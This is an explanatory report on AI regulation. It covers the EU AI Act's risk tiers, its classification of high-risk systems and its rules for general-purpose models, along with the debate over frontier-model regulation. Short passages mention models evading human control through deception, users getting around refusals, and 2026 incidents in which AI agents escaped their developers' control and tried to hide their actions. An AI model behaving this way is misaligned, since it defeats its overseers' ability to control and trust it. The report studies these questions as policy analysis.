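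The Commission's legislative proposal of 21 April 2021 replaced this test with a list of high-risk uses. It also banned a few practices, required transparency for some other systems, and left the rest alone, creating the four tiers that the Act still uses.

Each version was easier to apply than the one before. A company would have needed an assessment of likelihood and severity to find its level in the German pyramid, whereas under the 2021 proposal it could mostly look up its product. But this meant that lawmakers assessed the risk once for a whole class of products, so a careful company would have the same duties as a careless one with the same kind of product. The Seveso rules similarly put chlorine plants in the same tier however well their owners run them.

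### How the Act classifies a system

Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reprints the main classification rules as lawmakers amended them in July 2026. Together with the bans and the transparency duties, they amount to six steps:

1. Check whether the Act bans the practice. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine bans, including those on social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or character) and on inferring emotions in workplaces and schools. Eight have applied since February 2025. The ninth, which covers "nudification" apps, took effect in December 2026.
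2. Check whether the system belongs to a regulated product. It is high-risk if it is a product under one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and if the product also needs an outside assessment before sale. AI in robot-assisted surgery is an example. Since the 2026 amendments, features that only add convenience or efficiency don't count, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.
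3. Check whether the intended use is in Annex III. The annex covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area it names particular uses. Credit scoring is one of them, but detecting financial fraud is not.
4. If the use is in Annex III, check for an exception under Article 6(3). A system escapes the tier if it poses no significant risk because it does only a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or prepares for an assessment. The provider decides this for itself, but must record its reasons and register the system. A system that profiles people can never use the exception.
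5. Check for transparency duties. Providers of chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, for instance, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it. These duties can apply on top of the high-risk ones.
6. If none of these steps applies, the Act imposes no specific duties on the system.

Steps 2 and 3 depend on the system's intended purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines this as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers uses outside that purpose that people can be expected to try.

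### A CV-screening tool

The CV tool from the start of this report is high-risk because Annex III covers systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications", not because it is a regulated product. The exception in Article 6(3) doesn't apply, because ranking applicants by how well they are likely to perform is profiling. Having a recruiter review the ranking doesn't change the classification either. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so it can't also exempt them.

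The provider must then run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The European Commission's *Article 9* page sets out the steps. The provider identifies the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the tool as intended. It estimates how serious they are, including under foreseeable misuse, and adds any risks that emerge after sale. A CV tool might, for example, mark down gaps in employment and so disadvantage mothers. A foreseeable misuse is that a busy recruiter rejects everyone below a certain score without opening their CVs.

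The provider must remove or reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for those it can't remove, and give customers information and, where appropriate, training. It has to address only the risks it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

Before sale, the provider must also test the tool against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. A provider might decide, for example, that the tool must shortlist qualified women at no less than 95% of the rate for equally qualified men. If it shortlists 60 of 100 qualified men and 48 of 100 qualified women in a test, the ratio is 80% and the tool fails. But the Act doesn't set the 95% figure or any other, so the provider decides what remaining risk is acceptable, without published limits like those of Britain's HSE.

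Besides complying with Article 9, the provider must use suitable training data, write technical documentation before sale, have the system keep logs, make human oversight possible, and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. After sale, it must monitor the system and report serious incidents. For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider checks its own compliance and doesn't need an outside assessor's approval.

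### A spam filter

An ordinary spam filter triggers no duties at any step. It can still do harm, for example by hiding a job offer until the deadline has passed, but the harm is usually small and the use isn't in Annex III.

However, if the vendor adapts the same filter to discard unpromising job applications, it becomes a high-risk system. The code may have hardly changed, but an error can now keep somebody from getting a job. Use-based laws handle this kind of difference well.

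### A chatbot with no particular purpose

CEE Legal Matters points out that "intended purpose" comes from EU product safety law and fits systems such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot badly. The maker of a kettle can say what it is for, but a recruiter could use a chatbot sold as an assistant for any task to pick the best five of fifty CVs.

Annex III doesn't list helping with "any task" as a use. If the authorities take the provider's description literally, only transparency duties would apply to the chatbot, even though it does the same job as the CV tool.

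The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reject that reading. They treat a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents its system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude those uses, particularly when the system's capabilities make them feasible and foreseeable. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, but under them the chatbot is high-risk.

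It is then hard to say what the provider should test, because the chatbot can also mark exams, assess borrowers and summarise case law for a judge. Article 9 requires the chatbot to perform consistently for its intended purpose and meet thresholds appropriate to that purpose. A provider could choose a fairness threshold for hiring, but the chatbot would need a different threshold for each Annex III use it can perform, in each kind of organisation that might try it.

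The provider can avoid this by excluding high-risk uses. The draft guidelines say the exclusion must be clear and consistent everywhere, so a line in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing suggests otherwise. The chatbot is then no longer high-risk, even though its abilities haven't changed. If the recruiter uses it to screen CVs anyway, she may have changed its intended purpose. Anyone who makes a system high-risk in this way can take on the provider's duties, so she would have to document the system without having seen its training data.

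None of these answers is much use against someone who wants help with a biological weapon. Annex III doesn't cover weapons, and such a use is misuse by definition. Article 9 requires providers to consider foreseeable misuse, but only for high-risk systems. A chatbot's provider might therefore have to consider weapons because the chatbot can also rank job applicants, while a provider that convincingly ruled out hiring, lending and the other listed uses would not, even though the danger is the same.

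### Why sort by use at all?

Chatbots are a serious problem for this design, but it has advantages for most other AI. One is proportionality, since the EU treaties forbid the Union from doing more than its objectives require and the Commission believes that most AI systems pose little or no risk. Sorting by use lets a regulator ignore spam filters and concentrate on tools that screen CVs.

Another is technology neutrality, the principle that a law should treat different technologies alike if they have the same effects. Ebers argues that this is fair to competing products and keeps the law from needing constant revision. The recruitment entry supports him. The same duties apply to a CV tool whether it uses simple statistics or the latest language model, so lawmakers didn't have to rewrite the entry when the technology changed.

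The design also fits EU product law, which already had safety standards, assessment bodies and market inspectors. The EU had a constitutional reason to use product law too. As Ebers explains, it has no general power to harmonise national laws to protect human rights, but it can remove barriers to trade in the single market, and that power covers common rules for products.

The AI Act is far from a perfect fit with EU product law. EU medical device law lets a manufacturer accept a risk if the benefits outweigh it. Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act allows the same trade-off, for example when an opaque diagnostic system is more accurate than one whose reasoning doctors can follow. Both laws would apply to such a system. In 2026, lawmakers responded to such overlaps by giving the Commission power to limit some of the Act's duties where product law already protects people equally well.

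Product law also relies on technical standards, which turn phrases like "appropriate accuracy" into requirements an engineer can test. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Lawmakers cited the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

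### Did the list rest on evidence?

Ebers supports risk-based regulation but thinks the Act's categories are "largely arbitrary". CCIA Europe supported his research, though he describes it as independent. Much of his evidence comes from other scholars and the Commission. The Commission admitted in its impact assessment that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. It relied heavily on a public consultation with closed questions and suggested answers, and parts of its proposal departed from what respondents had agreed on. The Parliament and the Council then added bans and high-risk areas with little or no explanation.

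He finds the results too strict in some places and too lenient in others. A tool that detects duplicate records can start out as high-risk because of the sector it serves, and its provider must then show that the exception applies. A robot that chats with elderly people in care may escape the tier if it isn't a medical device, although it can affect their health. Since Article 9 covers only systems already in the high-risk tier, the Act doesn't require anyone to carry out that assessment for the robot. (He also objects that the Act excludes autonomous weapons and self-driving cars. This is less persuasive, because EU countries keep control over national security and the EU regulates vehicles under separate laws.)

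In the Commission's defence, better data hardly existed in 2021, partly because, the Commission said, there was a lack of mechanisms for monitoring AI. If it had waited for a good record of harm, more people would have been harmed first. A fixed list is also easier for a small company to use than a case-by-case assessment, which can also go wrong.

The Commission can also add a use to the list in Annex III if it is at least as risky as those already there. The Commission must consider, among other things, any documented harm or serious concerns, whether people can opt out, whether the outcome is reversible, and how large the benefits are. Ebers would prefer a separate test for benefits, but he thinks the Commission could use its existing powers to correct much of what is wrong with the list.

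These powers are better suited to ordinary harms than to catastrophic ones. The Commission can add a use only within the eight existing areas, and none of them covers helping to develop weapons. To add it, the Parliament and the Council would have to change the law.

### Should rights be on a scale?

Access Now, a digital rights group, argued in 2021 that the EU should base its AI rules on rights instead of risks. On this view, a person's right not to suffer discrimination shouldn't depend on how useful the discriminating system is to everyone else. France's national human rights commission (CNCDH) took up part of this argument in its *Opinion on the impact of artificial intelligence on fundamental rights* (2022). The CNCDH wanted more bans than the European Commission had proposed, and rights for people affected by algorithmic decisions, including a right to have a human intervene.

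Ebers develops the objection by arguing that risk assessments usually measure harm across a population, so a very serious harm to a few people can go unnoticed in the total. For example, a CV tool could be accurate for almost everyone but always reject applicants with a disability that affects one person in 10,000. Fixing this flaw would barely change the overall error rate.

This argument fits poorly with his complaint that the Act neglects benefits. If regulators gave more weight to the convenience of millions of users, that convenience would outweigh harm to a small group even more easily.

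The usual reply is that rights law also involves weighing interests. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on most rights if they are necessary and proportionate and leave the essence of the right intact. Only a few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, are absolute. A court often has to balance interests even when its ruling is only that a practice is legal or illegal.

This answers the claim that rights can never be weighed, but it leaves open who should weigh them. In court, an independent judge does so, and the affected person can argue her case. Under Article 9, the company that wants to sell the product does so, usually before any applicant knows the product exists.

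Data protection and discrimination law still apply alongside the Act, so a provider can comply fully with Article 9 and its customer can still be held liable for discrimination. The Act itself gives individuals few rights. Ebers lists a right to complain to the authorities and a right to an explanation of certain decisions, and calls these rights rudimentary.

The two approaches can also work together. The Data Ethics Commission wanted to combine its five levels with stronger rights to information, and it proposed extending some of those rights to decisions in which software only advises a human. But it also wanted to replace the GDPR's restriction on fully automated decisions with a more flexible, risk-based rule, a change many rights advocates would oppose.

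### The first attempts to include general-purpose systems

The 2021 proposal had no special rules for AI without a specific purpose. Governments began to address this that November in the Council, where ministers from the member states negotiate EU laws. Under a compromise text from Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring the system under the Act. Whoever gave it a regulated purpose, for instance by turning it into a recruitment product, would become the provider and take on the Act's duties.

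This kept the classification by use intact, and the company that builds the recruitment product does know what it is for. But that company may be a ten-person start-up, and the Act would make it responsible for the data and design of a model that a much larger company trained. It could test the finished product but couldn't retrain the model or inspect the training data.

France took over the chair in 2022 and moved some of the duties back to the original developer. The Council adopted its full position under Czech leadership on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The position defined a general-purpose AI system as one that its provider intends to perform "generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition, translation or answering questions. If customers could use such a system for a high-risk purpose, or build it into a high-risk system, its provider would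 have to meet the high-risk requirements. The Commission would first have up to 18 months after the Act entered into force to adapt those requirements to what was technically feasible.

A provider could avoid these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. The exclusion had to be made in good faith, and it didn't count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that customers would ignore it. A provider that learned of such misuse had to take steps to stop it. Foreseeable misuse could therefore bring a system into the high-risk tier, whereas elsewhere in the text it mattered only for systems already in that tier.

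The Council had come close to regulating systems by what they can do, but an ability still counted only if it served a listed use. A model that could rank job applicants or mark exams would have been covered, but the ability to help design a pathogen would not have triggered high-risk duties.

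## 2023: the argument for regulating models by their capabilities

Seven months after the Council adopted its position, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) argued that governments should regulate the most capable models based on what those models might be able to do, rather than on listed uses or the uses their developers intended. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and did not necessarily all endorse every claim.

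"Frontier AI Regulation" defined a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that "could" have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Such abilities include helping a non-expert make a new biological weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. The word "could" matters because many of the paper's proposals apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous.

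"Frontier AI Regulation" left out narrow models, even dangerous ones. Researchers had already used a drug-discovery system to propose 40,000 toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons. But someone who deliberately builds such a tool knows what it is for, so ordinary law can hold them responsible.

### Surprise, misuse and spread

Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. As developers add computing power and data, a model's average error falls fairly smoothly, but some skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes improved suddenly. Other researchers had called these jumps a "mirage" created by the way tests score answers, since steady improvement can look sudden when a test only gives credit for a fully correct answer. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model's errors on each digit are independent. As its accuracy on each digit rises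 steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of getting the whole answer right goes from about 3% to 17% to 59%.

Anderljung and colleagues replied that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, for example, whether a self-driving car crashes. Nobody knows in advance which smoother measure would predict that score. A regulator could therefore be surprised even if the underlying skill had grown steadily.

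Models can also become more capable after release. Users found that asking a model to think step by step improved its answers. Developers can connect a model to a search engine or train it further on specialist data. A safety test therefore covers a model only as it was when tested, with the tools it had then.

Even a known danger is hard to block. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals. Many requests are also harmful only in a context the developer can't see. For example, a model that writes good advertising copy can write propaganda in much the same way.

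Finally, AI abilities spread beyond the company that first develops them. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, but a finished one was far cheaper to run, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one. In February that year, Meta announced its LLaMA model and let researchers apply for access. Within a week, people had posted it on several websites in breach of the terms. Competitors can also catch up independently. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a better language model.

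### Where a law based on use fails

These problems undermine different parts of a use-based law. A provider can't declare a purpose for an ability it hasn't discovered, so the law can't classify the model by that use. Stricter rules for hospitals and power companies wouldn't do much to stop criminals and hostile governments, which are much harder to regulate.

EU product law also applies too late, only once a model reaches the market, and a thief can copy the model before then. A developer may also never release its model, because the developer only wants to sell the inventions the model helps to produce.

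Product law also relies on correcting mistakes. If a kettle is faulty, the manufacturer can recall it and compensate anyone it burned. But nobody can recall a leaked model, and some harms are too large for compensation. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted to regulate development only where the possible harm was so serious that later remedies would not be enough.

Some of this doesn't require a law aimed at models. The Seveso rules already impose duties on chemical plants before they start operating. The target has to change because the use is unknown, so a regulator has to look at the model or its developer instead.

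Kolt, a legal scholar and one of the 24 authors, explained in *Algorithmic Black Swans* why the draft AI Act had focused on immediate harms rather than "black swans", extreme events that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards, such as the 2008 financial crisis. He traced this focus to the draft's roots in product safety law, which he called a fundamentally individualistic approach. It protects the individual consumer, so it addresses a biased hiring tool more easily than damage to a whole society.

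He pointed out that the risk of malicious use appeared only twice in the draft's 85 articles. The draft also exempted systems developed for scientific research, although a research tool can help design a chemical weapon even if it is never sold. He also complained that a provider of a general-purpose system could escape its duties by telling users in the manual to avoid high-risk uses. That complaint is overstated, because the Council set conditions on such exclusions.

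Kolt didn't expect the market to fill these gaps. If a coding assistant introduces a security flaw into widely used software, the people who lose money may never have heard of the assistant, so its developer bears only a fraction of the cost. Competition makes this worse, because a company that spends longer on safety may lose customers to one that doesn't.

Kolt's remedies included using several unrelated safeguards, so that one failure doesn't defeat them all, and giving worst cases more weight in cost-benefit analysis. The extra weight resembles the steeper Dutch limit on chemical accidents. Regulators would still be weighing risks, though in a different way. Kolt's idea of a catastrophe also went beyond weapons and cyberattacks to include social media algorithms that gradually erode trust in democracy. Rules for frontier models would miss many of those algorithms because they aren't particularly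 advanced.

### Standards and four levels of risk

Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks for regulation. Experts, companies and civil society would write safety standards and update them frequently. Reporting duties, audits and whistleblower protections would show regulators what companies were developing. Governments would need ways to make companies comply, because the authors doubted that self-regulation would be enough.

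Under their initial standards, a developer would test a model during and immediately after training. The tests would look for dangerous abilities and check how reliably the model did what its developer and users intended. Outside experts would need enough time and access to do their own tests. After release, the developer would run a lighter assessment, perhaps every three months, and before any large update.

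The authors also suggested stricter practices for the future. Developers might have to predict a new model's abilities from smaller versions before training it. Standards might limit how far a model's computing power could exceed that of the largest model already known to be safe.

The test results would decide how the developer could release the model.

| Assessed risk | Example | Possible response |
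|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that can answer elementary biology questions and some high-school ones | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but significant uncertainty | An assistant that can synthesise scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Limits on who can obtain the trained model, and close monitoring for perhaps 12 months |
| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that can help create vaccines but also predict which pathogens would escape them | Identity checks on users, bans on some applications |
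| Severe risks | An assistant that can design a pathogen capable of a COVID-level pandemic and order its manufacture | No release, protection against theft, possible deletion |

These are risk tiers, since the restrictions grow with the assessed risk, and so the proposal looks much less like a separate philosophy. Under the proposal, an ability counts as dangerous only if it significantly adds to what people could already do without the model, and the decision on release would also take benefits into account.

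But the examples in the table describe abilities, with no estimate of how likely anyone is to use them for harm. The scheme also has a separate tier for uncertainty, where a developer must take precautions even though its tests have found nothing severe. So in practice it mixes hazard, risk and precaution, much as the Seveso rules do.

A regulator also has to decide which models to cover before their abilities are clear. One option was a compute threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs during training. This much computation would cost around $100 million or more, by the paper's estimate. The threshold is simple, a developer can check it before training starts, and a company that reaches it can probably afford to comply.

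The main weakness of a fixed computation threshold is that better algorithms produce more capable models with the same amount of computation, so models below the threshold become more dangerous over time. The authors suggested lowering the threshold by formula, much as governments adjust some legal sums for inflation. Someone could also take an openly available model from just below the threshold and train it further. Some authors preferred a definition covering any attempt to develop new and broad abilities, but the group was not fully satisfied with any of the options.

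### Licences

Anderljung and colleagues treated licensing as the strictest way to enforce the standards. Under a deployment licence, as with drug approval, a company would have to show that its model met the standards before releasing it widely. A development licence would apply earlier and could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before training. Regulating research itself has precedents. American law requires special certificates for experimental aircraft, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government.

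They thought only the highest-risk activities would justify a licence, and that requiring one for the models of 2023 could be excessive. Regulators would first need good standards and enough expert staff. According to Kolt, however, the American senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences for general-purpose AI in September 2023, with an independent body to run the system and audit developers.

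### The Bletchley Declaration

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also said that developers of such models had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing.

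The governments did not treat this as a rival to risk-based regulation. They resolved to build "risk-based policies" in response to the dangers of frontier models, and said countries might classify risks according to their own circumstances. This is not very strong evidence of how governments saw the issue, because a text that so many countries had to accept was bound to leave room for different approaches.

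The Declaration created no licences or other binding duties. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, Britain instead set up an AI Safety Institute to test models, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was to lead a report on the state of the science. That report grew into the International AI Safety Report. Governments therefore started by gathering information they lacked, which was one of Anderljung and colleagues' building blocks, and left the question of licences open.

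### Do the probabilities matter?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, became prominent critics of this approach. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argued that nobody has a sound method for estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction, because there are no past cases and no reliable theory to base an estimate on. Insurers, by contrast, can estimate the risk of car accidents from records of past ones, and astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to rare large ones because they understand the physics.

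Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the risk by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. Estimates near the top of the experts' range were at least 100 times higher than those near the bottom of the forecasters' range.

It might seem sensible to trust whoever has the better track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor showed why this fails for rare events. Imagine a perfect forecaster who always gives the true probability, and a second who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second could put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. To see how long it would take to catch this, call the 1% floor ε:

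- Under a logarithmic scoring rule, their average scores differ by roughly ε², or 0.0001. Luck affects scores much more than that, so it would take about 1/ε⁴, or 100 million, forecasts to tell them apart.
- Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the difference is roughly ε³. It would take about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a guess reasonable people can reject isn't enough. They wanted policies that would help on balance even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

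A staff member at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that forecasts make people accountable, because others can check who predicted AI progress well. That works for milestones such as test results, which Narayanan and Kapoor agree are useful to forecast, but it doesn't solve the problem with rare events. A reader who commented on their essay made the better argument that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, so a good policy should also work if the risk is high.

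The case for regulating frontier models doesn't depend on knowing the probability of extinction. Anderljung and colleagues proposed looking for specific dangerous abilities, just as the Seveso rules are based on how many tonnes of chlorine a site holds. Unreliable probabilities are a much bigger problem for the case for halting AI development, because a halt would impose a huge burden and its benefit depends heavily on how likely extinction is. Testing and reporting are much less burdensome, so they make sense across a wider range of estimates. Licensing falls in between.

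### Should society build resilience instead?

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and doubt that anyone can reliably identify its risks before people use it. They therefore favour resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and limit the damage. Against bioweapons, this means restricting dangerous materials and equipment, which would help whether a terrorist got advice from a chatbot, a website or a textbook.

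They oppose "nonproliferation", their term for policies, including licences, that try to limit who has powerful AI. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and training keeps getting cheaper. Concentrating AI in a few companies also creates single points of failure. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in a dominant AI model could similarly expose every product built on it. If a regulator relies on keeping a model secret and the model leaks, there may be no second defence.

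They also criticise the AI Act's original design, arguing that calling a whole field such as hiring "high-risk" can be a mistake because tasks within it vary so much. Software that rejects an applicant matters far more than software that only reads a scanned form. The Act's exception for narrow procedural tasks partly addresses this problem.

The journalist Derek Thompson disagreed in a 2026 essay. He thought AI was abnormal enough to justify extraordinary rules on what companies could sell, remarking that cars changed the world but never turned themselves into fighter jets or coronaviruses. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They considered a measure more extraordinary if it acted before there was evidence of harm, restricted people who weren't directly responsible, or bypassed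 normal lawmaking.

Their best historical example is encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, but later withdrew the restrictions, and online banking came to depend on the technology. Free tools that automatically find software flaws also turned out to help defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI could give attackers the advantage for a while, particularly against hospitals, schools and small government agencies.

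Resilience and frontier regulation partly overlap. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and said the rules they proposed should complement such defences. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time. Both sides support transparency and protection for whistleblowers. They disagree mainly about licences and limits on releasing models openly.

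Resilience is also hard to put into practice. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that it requires many agencies to cooperate, and that the American federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures both sides supported. Regulating a few companies may be a worse defence in theory but may be easier to achieve.

### Present harms and protected incumbents

Another objection is that focusing on catastrophe takes attention away from harms people already suffer. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument about extinction risk. Anderljung and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They called for urgent action on the risks of current systems and said many of their standards would also suit ordinary models. Kolt likewise wanted governments to address bias and privacy problems alongside larger dangers, and believed that far more resources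 were already going to those problems than to the larger dangers.

Someone can also oppose strict rules for frontier models and still support rules on present harms. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, the argument of *AI as Normal Technology* doesn't extend to laws on deepfakes or misinformation. But legislators' time and regulators' staff are limited, so work on catastrophe could crowd out work on discrimination. Whether it does is an empirical question, and both sides have offered more assertions than measurements.

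One worry is that licensing would favour incumbents, because large companies have the money, lawyers and safety experts that a licence takes. Some of the people who wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* worked for the companies most likely to get the first licences. The paper acknowledged that licensing could concentrate power, and that a regulator dependent on industry's expertise might end up serving industry. It suggested subsidies for smaller developers, independent expertise, and waiting periods before regulators could take jobs at the companies they had regulated.

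Their proposed exemption for models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP would protect universities and most start-ups. It wouldn't help a company about to train its first model above that threshold, which is the kind of competitor an incumbent would fear. They also suggested minimum requirements for openly released models trained with ten or a hundred times less computation, so open developers might face restrictions below the threshold.

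On the other hand, duties on model developers can help small companies that build products on their models. Slovenia's 2021 compromise would have left these companies with the full burden of compliance, and moving some duties to the developer would reduce it. Licensing might therefore protect the largest developers from competition while making compliance easier for many of their customers.

### How the premises have held up

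The premise that harm can come before release has held up best. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their developers' control, some of them during tests. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Their concession is particularly good evidence because they are critics of frontier regulation who had originally argued that the risks arose mainly in deployment.

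They also admitted underestimating how quickly AI could improve at cybersecurity. AI's abilities are uneven, so slow progress in one area is a poor guide to progress in another. That supports the claim that dangerous abilities can arrive unexpectedly, but not that they appear in sudden jumps.

Evidence that AI abilities spread quickly supports the concern about their spread more than the case for licensing. In their earlier 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that publicly available models were at most a few months behind the frontier. A licence that holds back one company's model may therefore delay the spread of its abilities by only a few months. That delay is valuable only if hospitals and software companies use it to fix their defences.

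The premise that a single failure could be irreversible and catastrophic has the least direct evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the escaped agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. They take this as evidence that warning signs will appear well before a disaster. The incidents are consistent with that view, but a system that was good at hiding its actions would produce fewer warnings, so early incidents can't show that later ones will be equally visible.

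In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan still considered the "normal technology" view correct "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. He and Kapoor now want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also support standards for how AI companies govern themselves and more investment in controlling agents. Such standards could apply to a company before it released anything, as Anderljung and colleagues wanted, without requiring it to get a licence.

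## 2023 and 2024: the AI Act gains a category for systemic risk

ChatGPT passed 100 million users by January 2023, weeks after the Council had settled its position on the AI Act. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own, so its members had several months to decide what to do about the kind of model that ChatGPT runs on. They called such models "foundation models", a term Stanford researchers had coined in 2021.

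Parliament adopted its text on 14 June 2023. According to Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, it would have required developers of foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable dangers to people's health, safety and rights, the environment, and democratic government. They would have had to involve independent experts and document any risks they couldn't remove. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have had to guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

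The Council had wanted to regulate a general-purpose system only if customers could use it for a listed high-risk purpose. Parliament dropped that condition, so developers would have had duties simply for building such a model. But it applied the same rules to every foundation model, whether a small start-up or OpenAI had built it. It also put these rules in the part of the Act on high-risk uses, where they fitted badly because they didn't depend on how a model was used.

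Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, had to negotiate a final text with Parliament. The negotiators discussed sorting the models into tiers, with basic duties for all and extra duties for "very capable" models and for general-purpose systems "at scale", meaning systems with very many users.

### Google and three governments object

Google objected to the tiers in an October 2023 lobbying paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, calling them a "radical departure" from the original law. Google wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications, with a code of practice for developers of the most advanced models.

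Google argued that none of the proposed measures of size tracks risk. A compute threshold would treat two models trained with the same amount of computation alike, even if only one of the companies checked its data for bias and kept testing its model for safety. User numbers are no better, because a few officials who rely on a model for critical decisions can do more damage than millions of people who use it for trivial tasks. Google preferred tests of what a model can do, which it compared to crash tests for cars.

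Much of this is reasonable, but the comparison with crash tests leaves out that someone has to decide which models need testing. Google opposed mandatory outside testing that applied regardless of identified risk, and it conceded that good tests mostly didn't exist yet. It also wrote that harmful capabilities, rather than scale alone, drive risk. That is nearly the premise of *Frontier AI Regulation*, published three months earlier with Google DeepMind employees among its authors. If that premise is right, a law limited to high-risk applications would miss the danger.

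In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper making a similar argument. They held that the risk lay in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself, and proposed codes of conduct for foundation models, with no penalties at first.

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. According to Kutterer, it took much of its substance from Parliament and its structure from the Council. Providers of general-purpose models must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models "with systemic risk" have further duties. Providers of models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the basic duties, unless the models pose systemic risk.

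The negotiators considered compute thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP for the upper tier and settled on 10^25, a tenth of the figure Anderljung and colleagues had offered as an example. Ebers attributes the choice mainly to politics, because France and Germany had lobbied to keep their start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below the threshold.

If that was the aim, it didn't protect Mistral for long. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind AI models, estimates that the company used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large, released in February 2024, and 2.1 × 10^25 for its successor that July. These estimates are rough, and the first is very close to the threshold, but Mistral had probably crossed it before the Act entered into force in August 2024.

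### What counts as a systemic risk

Article 3(65), which Carey quotes in full, defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products built on it and the people who use them.

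The category then depends on "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Carey calls this recursive, since the standard moves whenever a better model appears. A model that was among the best in 2024 no longer matches the best in 2026, but it still has all its earlier capabilities, including the ability to help someone make a pathogen if it had that in 2024.

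The words "specific to" are also ambiguous. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it published a list of the model's risks, from false answers to help with weapons. Kutterer points out that OpenAI had already seen most of them in smaller models. One new risk was that GPT-4, when linked to other systems, could find ways around its own safeguards. Lawmakers can hardly have meant "specific" as "new in the most advanced models", because that would exclude large-scale disinformation, however harmful, and Recital 110 lists disinformation as an example. A more sensible reading is that the advanced capabilities must make the risk substantially worse.

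Systemic risk in the Act therefore differs from catastrophic risk. It includes discrimination and damage to democratic debate, which may never involve a single disastrous event. But the category excludes a narrow biological model that could help design a toxin, because it isn't a general-purpose model.

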